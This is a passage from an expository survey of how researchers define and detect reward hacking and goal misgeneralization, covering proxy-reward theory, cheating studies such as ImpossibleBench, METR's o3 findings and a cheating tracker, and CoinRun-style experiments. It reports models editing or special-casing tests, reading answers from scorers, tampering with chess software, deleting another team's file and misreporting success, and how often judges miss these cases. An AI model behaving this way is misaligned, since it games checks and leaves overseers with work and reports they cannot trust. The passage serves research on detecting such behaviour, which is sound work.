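Here χ² measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's. The true return improves by at least the right-hand side, the gain in proxy return minus a penalty for differing from the reference policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy return has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true return has risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true return may have fallen.

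Training with this penalty worked well in the traffic simulator. The true return rose to about −1,150, compared with −2,300 for the reference policy and −930 for a system trained directly on the true reward. But this result is for the best penalty strength Laidlaw and colleagues tried, which they identified using the true reward. A developer without the true reward could not choose the penalty strength this way.

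Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against a whole set of possible true rewards. Their set 𝓡 contains every reward function with a chosen correlation r to the proxy, and they look for the policy with the best worst case:

max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>R∈𝓡</sub> J(π,R)

This kind of caution can help with the two parcel rules. Suppose the company knows that it wanted to single out either glass or stickers, but nobody remembers which. At the second depot, following either rule might get only 60 of the 100 parcels right. A system that tossed a coin for each of the 40 parcels on which the rules disagree would get about 80 right on average, whichever purpose the company had, so the worst case improves even though nobody has learned what the company wanted.

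In their experiments, Liu and colleagues achieved better worst-case returns than the earlier penalty method, with competitive true returns. They had to choose r themselves by comparing worst-case returns, and used values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to make this choice. A version that assumed the true reward was a weighted sum of known features did less well when the test used features missing from training.

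Both methods have a more basic limit, which is that correlation restricts the true reward only for states and actions that the reference policy visits. The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues does not apply to a policy that visits any others, and the set used by Liu and colleagues includes rewards that are arbitrarily low for unvisited cases. No parcels like the disputed ones appeared at the first depot, so for those parcels these methods can only justify caution.

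### Repairing the proxy

Asking people for more information can reduce the set of possible true rewards. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) derives measurable outcomes from a task description, then asks people for their preferences. All the sets of weights on those outcomes that agree with the answers form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and several reward functions usually remain possible. Inverse reward design instead treats the proxy as evidence of what its designer wanted.

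Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy and learn a correction g to add to it. Their method repeatedly trains a policy on the current reward, shows a judge examples of its behaviour beside examples from a reference policy, and adjusts g to fit the judge's preferences. The adjustment mostly leaves the proxy alone where it already agrees with the judge. Where they disagree, it favours lowering the reward for the rejected behaviour over raising the reward for the preferred behaviour.

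In four of the environments that Laidlaw and colleagues used, this method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and generally needed fewer preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it scores at least as high as the reference policy on the true reward. The proof assumes a judge who makes no errors and compares every pair of examples.

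The guarantee is modest, as the parcel company's table shows. If each policy always behaves in the same way, the method trains B and asks the judge to compare it with sorting by hand. The judge prefers B, and the proxy also scores B higher, so the method makes no correction and the company never discovers A. Repeated training can also uncover new faults. In the insulin simulation, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

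The judge in these experiments was a computer program that generated preferences from the true reward. Researchers often test such methods this way because collecting so many expert judgements would be too expensive. Such a test shows that the method can recover an existing reward function, but not whether people's answers would together define one.

### What the true reward takes for granted

The definitions of Skalse and Laidlaw are behavioural and depend only on the returns of policies. Researchers can use them to distinguish hacking from incompetence without making any claim about a system's motives, and have proved theorems with them that the looser idea of "what H wants" could not support. But the definitions take the intent as given. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and a system trained on it keeps strict lockdowns even when few people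 are infected. This counts as hacking because the researchers included political cost in the true reward. A health official who thinks politics should play no part in the decision might regard the proxy as the true reward and the strict policy as correct.

The intent may also not fit into a single reward function. Reinforcement learning often relies on the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives the conditions under which this is true. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

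Suppose the company receives two identical parcels, one at each depot, and wants both to travel on the same type of belt, whichever type that is. Ranking "both gentle" above "gentle, then ordinary" requires a higher reward for the gentle belt at the second depot, but ranking "both ordinary" above "ordinary, then gentle" requires a higher reward for the ordinary belt there. No reward that scores each parcel separately can do both. The company can solve this by making the reward for the second parcel depend on which belt the first one took, but only if it notices the problem. Skalse and colleagues found similar limits in an environment with two states and two actions, where reward functions could produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of the four deterministic policies.

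*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward can always express a single desired deterministic policy by giving +1 whenever the system does what that policy would do and −1 otherwise. However, writing this reward requires already knowing the right action in every situation, which the training signal fails to specify. The paper also shows that adding up rewards can represent preferences over many possible outcomes only if those preferences satisfy an additivity condition as well as the usual requirements of rational choice.

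According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward function also cannot encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. For example, a manager who cannot say how many late parcels would be as bad as one broken heirloom has no complete ranking of policies. Where her ranking has gaps, neither definition of hacking determines what counts as hacking. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites a proof that several rewards kept separate can express goals that a single reward cannot, but the definitions of hacking would then need a rule for cases in which those rewards disagree.

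Even if a true reward exists, its designer may be unable to state it. In their work on catastrophic performance, Marklund and colleagues assume that people could specify their own preferences if they had enough time. The true reward is then the function the designer would eventually have written. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information about that function, measured in bits, the designer would have to convey. The company's 100 two-way labels contain at most 100 bits. Under the conditions of the paper's theorems, a sufficiently capable system that maximizes a fixed reward for outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies impractically many bits. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids this and still yields valuable results.

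Laidlaw and colleagues could not write the true reward for their language-model experiment themselves, so they used a small reward model, trained to predict human preferences, as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. In the other environments, they also trained a system directly on the true reward to see how good the results could get. They skipped this step for the language model because they had found that, with enough training, a system could hack the larger reward model too.

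## Reward hacking in practice: deciding that a language model cheated

The formal definitions of reward hacking compare a proxy reward with a true reward, but nobody has written down the true reward for most of the work that language models do. When a company asks a model to write a program, it usually checks the result with tests, which run the program on sample inputs and compare its answers with the right ones. The proxy reward is the share of tests it passes. Anything else the company wanted exists only in its instructions and in the minds of its staff.

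The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a score as a compressed version of what people want. Very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can receive the same score. A researcher therefore cannot recognize a hack from the score alone and needs some other reference standard.

The term "reward hacking" has also become looser. The evaluation organization METR points out in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that a finished model receives no reward for its score on an evaluation. Researchers who say that such a model "reward hacks" mean that it cheats, probably because cheating earned rewards during training.

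### Hidden tests

Suppose the delivery company asks a model to write a program that calculates postage. The price is £3 for the first kilogram and £2 for each further kilogram or part of one. The model can see three tests, which require £3 for a 1 kg parcel, £5 for 2 kg and £9 for 3.5 kg. The company keeps a fourth test hidden and does not use it for scoring. Four different programs could all get a perfect visible score:

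| Program | Visible tests | Hidden test: 2.2 kg costs £7 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the price rule | Passes all three | Passes |
| Stores the three visible answers and returns £0 for any other weight | Passes all three | Fails (£0) |
| Rounds to the nearest kilogram by mistake | Passes all three | Fails (£5) |
| Copies a solution that the company left on the computer | Passes all three | Passes |

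The reference standard here is the test writer's view of the right answers in some extra cases. It covers only the program's behaviour, so one failed test cannot show whether the program stored its answers or made a rounding mistake. More hidden tests would help, because the program with stored answers would fail nearly all of them, while the program with the rounding mistake would fail only some. The copied program would pass any number of hidden tests, since its answers are correct.

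NIST, the US standards agency, counts that kind of copying as cheating. It calls it "solution contamination" when an agent (a model that carries out a task through a series of actions) solves a task with information "beyond what was intended" and beyond what it would have in the realistic setting the evaluation imitates. To apply this definition, an evaluator has to determine where the answer came from and decide which information the task's designer meant to allow.

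Hidden tests can also miss the same cases as the visible ones, especially if the same person wrote both. If nobody at the company thought about parcels of zero weight, neither set will check how the program handles them.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

A model that fails a hidden test may have cheated or made a mistake. Researchers can make it easier to tell which by setting tests that a program should fail if it follows the instructions. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from two established collections of programming problems and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the postage task, a "one-off" alteration might change the price required for 2 kg from £5 to £6. A "conflicting" alteration would keep the £5 test and add the £6 test beside it. The researchers told the models to stop and explain the fault if they found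 a faulty test, rather than shape their code to pass it. The cheating rate is the share of these impossible tasks that a model passes.

GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones based on SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software with many files. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which consists of shorter, self-contained problems. Some models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others, including GPT-5, also wrote code that treated the tested cases specially.

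Zhong and colleagues use the written instructions as the reference standard for cheating. They slightly overstate the resulting score's accuracy when they call it a "noiseless proxy" for a model's tendency to cheat, because a language model wrote the alterations and they could check only some of them. For SWE-bench, they confirmed that both the original correct repair and the unrepaired code failed the altered tests. This check removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not run it on LiveCodeBench, which had no standard solutions.

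A valid alteration to a test can still mislead an honest programmer. Instructions for repairing software are often incomplete, and programmers treat tests as evidence of what the instructions mean. A single altered test may look like a clarification, whereas two tests that contradict each other are obviously broken. This might partly explain why GPT-5 passed more of the one-off tasks. The pass rate also excludes failed attempts to cheat, which METR found to be common in its own evaluations.

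On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when Zhong and colleagues made small changes in wording that made the instructions stricter. The loosest version asked for a program that followed the specification and passed all the tests. No program could do both, so the model violated part of the request whether or not it passed the tests. Counting only a pass as cheating assumes that the specification matters more. The strict version states this priority, so its results support the label "cheating" much better.

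Models also cheated less when they were allowed to give up. When Zhong and colleagues let them end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests from the models reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also lowered their scores on the original, solvable tasks.

A related method leaves the task solvable but plants a forbidden shortcut in it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapted a collection of command-line tasks this way, so that software could detect when an agent took the shortcut. The researcher decides in advance which route counts as a hack, so there is little room for dispute about the recorded cases. But an agent might cheat by a route that nobody planted, and the check would not record it.

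### A judge who reads the transcript

Most evaluations rely on a person or another language model to read a transcript of the agent's messages and actions, which often includes its written reasoning. The standard for deciding whether it cheated is the reader's opinion of what the task allowed.

Evaluators try to make that opinion more consistent by defining cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines it as actions that are out of scope or against the rules and achieve a goal through a solution "that the task was not meant to, or should not, permit". A judge can check fairly easily whether an action broke a written rule. To apply the rest of the definition, the judge needs to know what the task's designer meant, or decide what the designer should have allowed. AISI does not require deceptive intent, so an agent can cheat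 under this definition without knowing it.

METR's reviewers found several cases hard to classify. In one programming task, OpenAI's o3 often assumed that the answers were available on the computer and wrote code to read them, but there were no answers. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit from training, but acknowledged that it was unclear whether trying to read answers that don't exist is cheating. In another task, models often used operations that the instructions had forbidden. METR left that task out of its count because the models might have forgotten the instruction.

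Even when the definition is clear, judges miss cases. Zhong and colleagues could measure how often because they knew that every pass on their impossible tasks was a violation. Language-model judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks. METR compared a language-model judge with its practice of inspecting unusually high scores, using one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two hacks, the judge found two more, and the inspection of scores found one more. Both methods may have missed others.

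Judges also depend heavily on what the agent writes about its own actions. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) report results from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of agent transcripts labeled for hacking. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, a judge caught 62% of the hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when it saw only the actions. The judge also gave a median suspicion score of 0.94 out of 1 to runs in which the agent was told to hack but did not, compared with 0.05 for ordinary honest runs. Belenky and colleagues consider the high scores reasonable because the agents' reasoning discussed hacking, but the scores are wrong as verdicts on what the agents did.

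False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose an agent cheats in 20 of 1,000 runs. A judge that catches 62% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs would flag about 12 hacks and 49 honest runs, so only about one flagged run in five would be a real hack. METR, NIST and AISI have people review the cases that software flags. This removes many false alarms but does not recover the hacks the software missed, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. AISI estimated how many cases its judge missed by testing it on examples that people had already identified, so the estimate excludes hacks too subtle for those people to notice. Whether a judge's view of intent can be trusted is a larger problem than these errors.

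### Asking the model

METR also asked the model itself. On a task that involved writing fast code for a graphics processor, o3 planned to get the answer from the scoring system instead of calculating it. METR asked ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. But on some other tasks where METR believed o3 had cheated, o3 reliably answered that its actions were in line with what users wanted.

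Here the standard is the model's own account of what the user intended. A "no" is useful evidence because it rules out one innocent explanation, that the model couldn't tell its plan was a problem. The system that drove its boat in circles had no idea what a race was or what its designers wanted, whereas o3 could recognize the problem with its plan. But the ten answers all concern the same plan, and a model may recognize a problem only when asked about it. The reasoning that o3 wrote while working is better evidence of what it considered at the time. OpenAI ran a METR classifier over o3's reasoning in 2,752 earlier queries. METR then reviewed the cases that the classifier had flagged most strongly and confirmed that o3 had reasoned about hacking in them.

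A "yes" is harder to interpret because the model might be defending what it did, it might have misunderstood the task, or the evaluator might be wrong about what the user wanted.

METR then changed the instructions for one task to see whether o3 had hacked because of a misunderstanding. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in most of the 20 runs with each instruction. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs. In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, the strictest instructions lowered o3's cheating rate from over 85% to 33%. The tasks were different, but Zhong and colleagues also told the models exactly what to do about a faulty test, while METR's added instructions referred to cheating or the intended solution in general terms.

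When AISI questioned newer models in 2026, their answers were less consistent than o3's had been about its graphics code. They did not reliably acknowledge attempts to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, and AISI thinks they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules. The models often wrote no reasoning about the action. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

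### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often agents based on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists the highest rates, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

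Faisal describes three kinds of behaviour that Gray Swan counts as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should not cross. This definition covers more than exploiting a faulty score. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The run would have passed a test that only measured free space. Classing it as cheating requires judging that the request also included leaving other people's work intact.

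The averages also don't show whether a model's cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios or spread across many. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of the runs of every scenario. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. That interval reflects how much the result might vary by chance, but not how much it might change if another evaluator drew the boundaries of cheating elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, which also makes it hard for outsiders to review the boundaries it chose.

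The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is unlikely to be due to chance, and it shows that the models behaved very differently by one consistent standard. The same gap might not appear under the standard that a particular company applies to its own work, and differences between models with similar scores are even less certain to hold.

### When the instructions are silent, narrow or too cautious

These methods give the same verdict on a model that rewrites its own score, but different verdicts when the instructions leave out something important. A well-known example is a chess experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Philip Ward, 2026) recounts that Palisade told models to win against a chess program they could not beat. The model o3 interfered with the game's software in 88% of its runs, and an earlier model, o1-preview,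 attempted something similar in 36% of 123 runs.

Ward comments that the models pursued the objective they were given. Nobody had told them to win by legal moves. But one could reasonably reply that the word "chess" already includes the rules, and most judges would call this a hack for that reason. The shared storage case is less obvious because an agent might not know that another team needed the file. A judge would see the damage with access to that team's files, but might miss it after reading only the request and the agent's messages. Contradictory tests cannot detect either violation unless there is a written constraint for them to contradict, and a hidden test would work only if its writer had thought of the constraint.

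The opposite problem arises when the user wants less than the evaluator assumes. Suppose an engineer at the delivery company wants to check that the testing software works before anyone writes the real postage program. She asks for a placeholder that passes the three visible tests. The program with three stored answers is now what she wants. It still fails the hidden test, and a judge who sees only the code will probably call it a cheat. The model would be right to answer "yes" if asked whether it had followed her intention. Whether the program is a cheat depends on her purpose, which a judge can learn only from her request or from someone else.

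A surprising method may also be better than the one the designer had in mind. If the company accepts parcels up to 30 kg and weighs them to the nearest 0.1 kg, there are 300 possible weights, and a program could store all 300 correct prices instead of calculating them. This is the same technique as storing the three visible answers, but it gives the right price for every parcel the company accepts, so it would pass any hidden test drawn from those parcels. An engineer who wanted speed might welcome it, but a judge who treats stored answers as a sign of cheating could still flag it. If the company later changes its prices, someone will have to replace the whole table, and whether that makes the solution a bad one depends on how much the company values easy maintenance.

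*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems and argues that the same search for high rewards produces both discoveries and exploits. One discovery it describes is "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was so unconventional that some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but it was legal, and AlphaGo won the game. The rules of Go specify which moves are allowed and who has won, so nobody needed to ask whether the move was a cheat. Software has no such complete set of rules, and METR notes that even when a computer can check the answer, telling a clever optimization from a fragile hack often requires expert knowledge of the task.

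### The prompt as an incomplete record of intent

In everyday use there may be no tests or score, so evaluators have to find other standards. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, taken from the public SWE-chat dataset and from the research organization Transluce's own use of such agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions. In one example, an agent announced that it had converted a set of tests to a new format, although it had deleted one that it could not convert. Misrepresentation is easier to identify than cheating in general, because a reader can compare what the agent said with what it did without knowing everything the user wanted. However, an agent that damages the user's work and reports it honestly would not count as misrepresenting its success.

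Another option is to start with users' complaints. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, presents 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, putting 43.4% under "overeagerness" and only 6.0% under "reward hacking". Nobody verified the reports, and some could come from users who had changed their minds about what they wanted. Users can also complain only about behaviour they notice, so successful deceptions would be missing.

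Belenky and colleagues propose a way to connect such cases to the theory of reward hacking. They suppose that a user has a latent intent I, a mental model of the desired result that includes which alternatives the user has rejected and why. The prompt P is a "lossy projection" of I, meaning it leaves out some of the intent. They treat P, which the agent works from, as the proxy reward and I as the true reward. An agent that satisfies the words of the prompt but violates the intent is therefore reward hacking, even if nobody is training it. For example, an agent asked to "make it fast" may write code that is fast but impossible to maintain.

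Under the proposal, the postage example can change from a cheat to a good solution without any change in the program, because the same visible tests can accompany different intents. The proposal also explains why adding a sentence to a prompt sometimes helps, since the sentence may restore part of what the prompt left out. This is not always enough. In METR's experiment, o3 continued to hack after METR had stated that it wanted the intended solution, even though o3 could identify its plan as contrary to the user's intention.

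As a formal account, the proposal is incomplete. A reward function assigns a value to every outcome, but somebody has to interpret a prompt before it can be used to rank two programs. "Make it fast" does not specify how much clarity to give up for speed. The latent intent may also have gaps. The user might never have considered a table of 300 prices, just as the manager had never considered a violin, and might decide whether it was acceptable only on seeing it. Belenky and colleagues describe a hack as a plan that the user "would not have accepted". This definition is counterfactual, so it needs a rule for what the user knows when accepting or rejecting the plan. They also overstate the theorem of Skalse and colleagues when they write that a proxy is unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant, since equivalent rewards are unhackable too.

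Belenky and colleagues suggest that labelled hacks could help people write better requests. An engineer could ask what the prompt left out that made cheating the easiest way to satisfy it. For the shared storage area, the missing instruction might be to keep any file that another team is using. The engineer could add that to the next prompt, but would discover it this way only after deciding that the deletion was a hack.

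## Goal misgeneralization: intent as the training objective carried into new situations

In goal misgeneralization, a system receives correct feedback throughout training but then competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Researchers who study this usually treat the training objective as the statement of intent and check whether the system still pursues it when its surroundings change. Unlike a system that hacks its reward, a system whose goal has misgeneralized scores badly in those situations on the reward used to train it.

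### Agents and devices

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem. It calls the training reward R the intended objective. If a system earns little of R in a new environment because it capably pursues another reward R′, the paper calls R′ the system's behavioral objective.

Low reward alone does not show that a system has the wrong goal, because it might simply be lost. To tell these cases apart, Langosco and colleagues distinguish agents, which are policies that pursue some reward, from devices, which are policies that respond to what they observe without optimizing anything. An observer records a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces, and calculates how probable it is under each hypothesis:

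p<sub>agt</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>R</sub> p<sub>agt</sub>(τ | R) η<sub>agt</sub>(R)

p<sub>dev</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>d</sub> p<sub>dev</sub>(τ | d) η<sub>dev</sub>(d)

η<sub>agt</sub>(R) is the observer's prior probability for an agent pursuing reward R, and η<sub>dev</sub>(d) is the same for device d. Each sum is a weighted average, or mixture, over possible agents or devices. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p<sub>agt</sub>(τ) > p<sub>dev</sub>(τ) on average for its trajectories in the new environment. The observer can also estimate the policy's goal, since the probability of R after seeing τ is proportional to p<sub>agt</sub>(τ | R) η<sub>agt</sub>(R).

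Langosco and colleagues calculated both mixtures for paths through a 20-by-20 grid. They generated the paths themselves to imitate different kinds of policy. In the table, a smaller number means the mixture assigns the path a higher probability.

| Path | −log p<sub>agt</sub> | −log p<sub>dev</sub> | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
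| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The mixtures correctly identify the wandering path as a capability failure, but they don't distinguish a policy that goes to the goal's old location from one that goes to its new location. Only the test reward does, so all the information about intent is in the first half of the definition.

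The calculation also depends on how the observer sets up the two groups. In the grid, the agents knew their position, while the devices could react only to the type of square in front of them. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the sums quickly become impossible to compute in large environments. They did not compute the sums in their experiments with trained networks, and instead judged the agents by watching their behavior.

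### CoinRun

The best known of these experiments uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

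When only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents missed the coin much less often in the test, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them throughout the level.

The original agents' goal is harder to identify, because moving right and looking for a wall would both explain what they did. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. It continued through the wall in all 114 cases, which supports "move right". But the network also contains a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those values. A researcher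 would therefore have inferred a different goal from the critic than from the agent's behaviour. The definition applies whichever goal is correct, since it only requires that the agent pursue something and earn little reward.

The judgment that the agents failed depends on treating the reward code as the intent. Hardly anyone would dispute that judgment, because the code gives reward for touching the coin wherever it is. But a designer who placed the coin to mark the finish, and wanted a character that runs to the end of the level, would be happy with the agents and would say that the reward was wrong for the new levels.

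### Adding a test of capability

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover systems trained without reinforcement learning. It has two building blocks. A model is capable of a task X in a setting Y if somebody can quickly tune it to do X well in Y, compared with teaching X from scratch. The tuning might consist of a better prompt or a little extra training. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, one can view it as performing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting,

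- the model's capabilities include those necessary to achieve the intended goal, which the scoring function s gives;
- its behaviour is not consistent with that goal; and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Nothing here requires the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

Their simplest example is an assistant that learns Alice's flight preferences from her past bookings. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its price, its number of stops and whether any of it is at night. Alice's weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant happens to learn 1, −5 and 2, as if she liked expensive flights and night flights. The first three rows below come from one of the two lists it learned from. The last two rows show a new choice, added for illustration.

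| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Training: price 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Training: price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Training: price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New: price 5, non-stop, day | −5 | 5 |
| New: price 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights pick the non-stop flight in training, because Alice dislikes stops so much that her other preferences never change the choice. When two non-stop flights are available, the assistant books the expensive one at night. This is goal misgeneralization because the assistant could have chosen better if someone had changed three weights. If Alice had cared about something the assistant doesn't record, such as legroom, no change to the weights would have helped.

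The two definitions classify cases of that second kind differently. Suppose the delivery company's sorting system had only a camera and no X-ray, so it could detect stickers but not glass. At the second depot, it would send parcels to the wrong belt in a consistent, goal-directed way. This counts as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but not under Shah and colleagues', because no quick tuning could make the system sort by glass.

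Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain why it helps to distinguish wrong goals from missing capabilities. They consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that predicts reward. Improving the outcome model should make the agent more competent in new situations, but if the reward model is biased, the agent will use that competence to pursue the wrong goal. An engineer who knew only that the agent generalizes badly might therefore improve its capabilities and make its behavior worse.

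The extra condition is imprecise because "quickly" has no fixed meaning. A model that needs 50 new examples is presumably capable, and one that needs as many as a fresh model is not, but no set number of examples separates the two. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

### Situations the reward does not cover

Both definitions apply only if the intended objective has a value in the new situation. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem).

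Neither object is a yellow line, so the training reward does not determine which one the agent should have chosen. Langosco and colleagues therefore say that this is goal misgeneralization if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". If the designers wanted yellow things, the agent succeeded 89% of the time. If they had never thought about it, the behaviour cannot be classed as success or failure. The designers also could not have relied on networks generally preferring colour, since the agents that Brown and Young trained in similar mazes tended to favour shape.

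Shah and colleagues go further in one example and illustrate the behaviour they would have wanted. An agent in a simulated landscape has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one, and it can observe this reward. In training it often had a partner, a simple program that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow that partner. For the test, they replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere. The agent kept following despite repeated penalties and did far worse than a policy that moves at random.

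The researchers' picture of the intended generalization shows the agent following the anti-expert to the first two spheres, noticing the penalty, and then exploring to find the right order by itself. A sensible agent would do this with the information it has, although visiting the correct spheres from the start would earn more reward. The researchers therefore added their own judgement, absent from the reward function, about how soon the agent should become suspicious.

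The example also shows how hard the capability condition is to check. Shah and colleagues list two capabilities the agent kept: crossing the landscape and imitating a partner. To behave as pictured, it would also have to search by trial and error when its partner is wrong. Its skill at following a partner does not show whether it could quickly learn to do this.

Sometimes the designers' written instructions show what they intended when the examples don't. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. In each, the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then answers. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" The ten dialogues are consistent with the rule "always ask something first". But the prompt also stated that the computer gives the answer once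 it knows the values of all variables, and 6 + 2 has none, so the question about 6 was clearly unintended.

No such sentence settles the case of InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store. GPT-3, which OpenAI tuned to make InstructGPT, had responded to the same question with more questions, such as how to get away with murder. The tuning clearly made the answers more informative, but whether the advice is goal misgeneralization depends on what the labellers preferred. Suppose OpenAI had shown 100 labellers the advice beside a refusal. If 60 had preferred the advice, the reward would have favoured it, and the fault would lie in the reward. If only 40 had preferred it, the same answer would be goal misgeneralization. If nobody rated anything similar, there was no feedback on such questions to be correct or incorrect, and the classification depends on what the labellers would have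 preferred.

Ngo and colleagues conjecture that the behaviour in this case came from goal misgeneralization rather than a misspecified reward, which is a firmer claim than Shah and colleagues make.

### How low is "low reward"?

Even when a reward covers every situation, someone has to decide how low a reward counts as bad performance. In their work on catastrophic performance, Marklund and colleagues point out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but never define low reward. Shah and colleagues do not specify a reference value either, although they show how a random policy performs in two of their examples.

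This matters little for the anti-expert. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually earn a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent's total was well below zero. CoinRun is less clear, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it. Suppose it does so in four levels out of ten, for an average reward of 4. That is well below what an agent that collects every coin would earn, but above the zero earned if nobody deploys the agent. Marklund and colleagues propose the value without deployment as the baseline, and by that measure this agent has done no harm.

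A third experiment by Langosco and colleagues is harder still to judge. Their agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. If it eventually opens every chest, it loses only time. Rewards were discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step in training, so a chest opened 100 steps late is worth about 10% less. The agent's interest in useless keys is clear, but whether a 10% loss is "low" is a judgment call. In practice, they also saw the agent get distracted by the keys it was already carrying, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and leave chests unopened.

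### Training on the situations that tell goals apart

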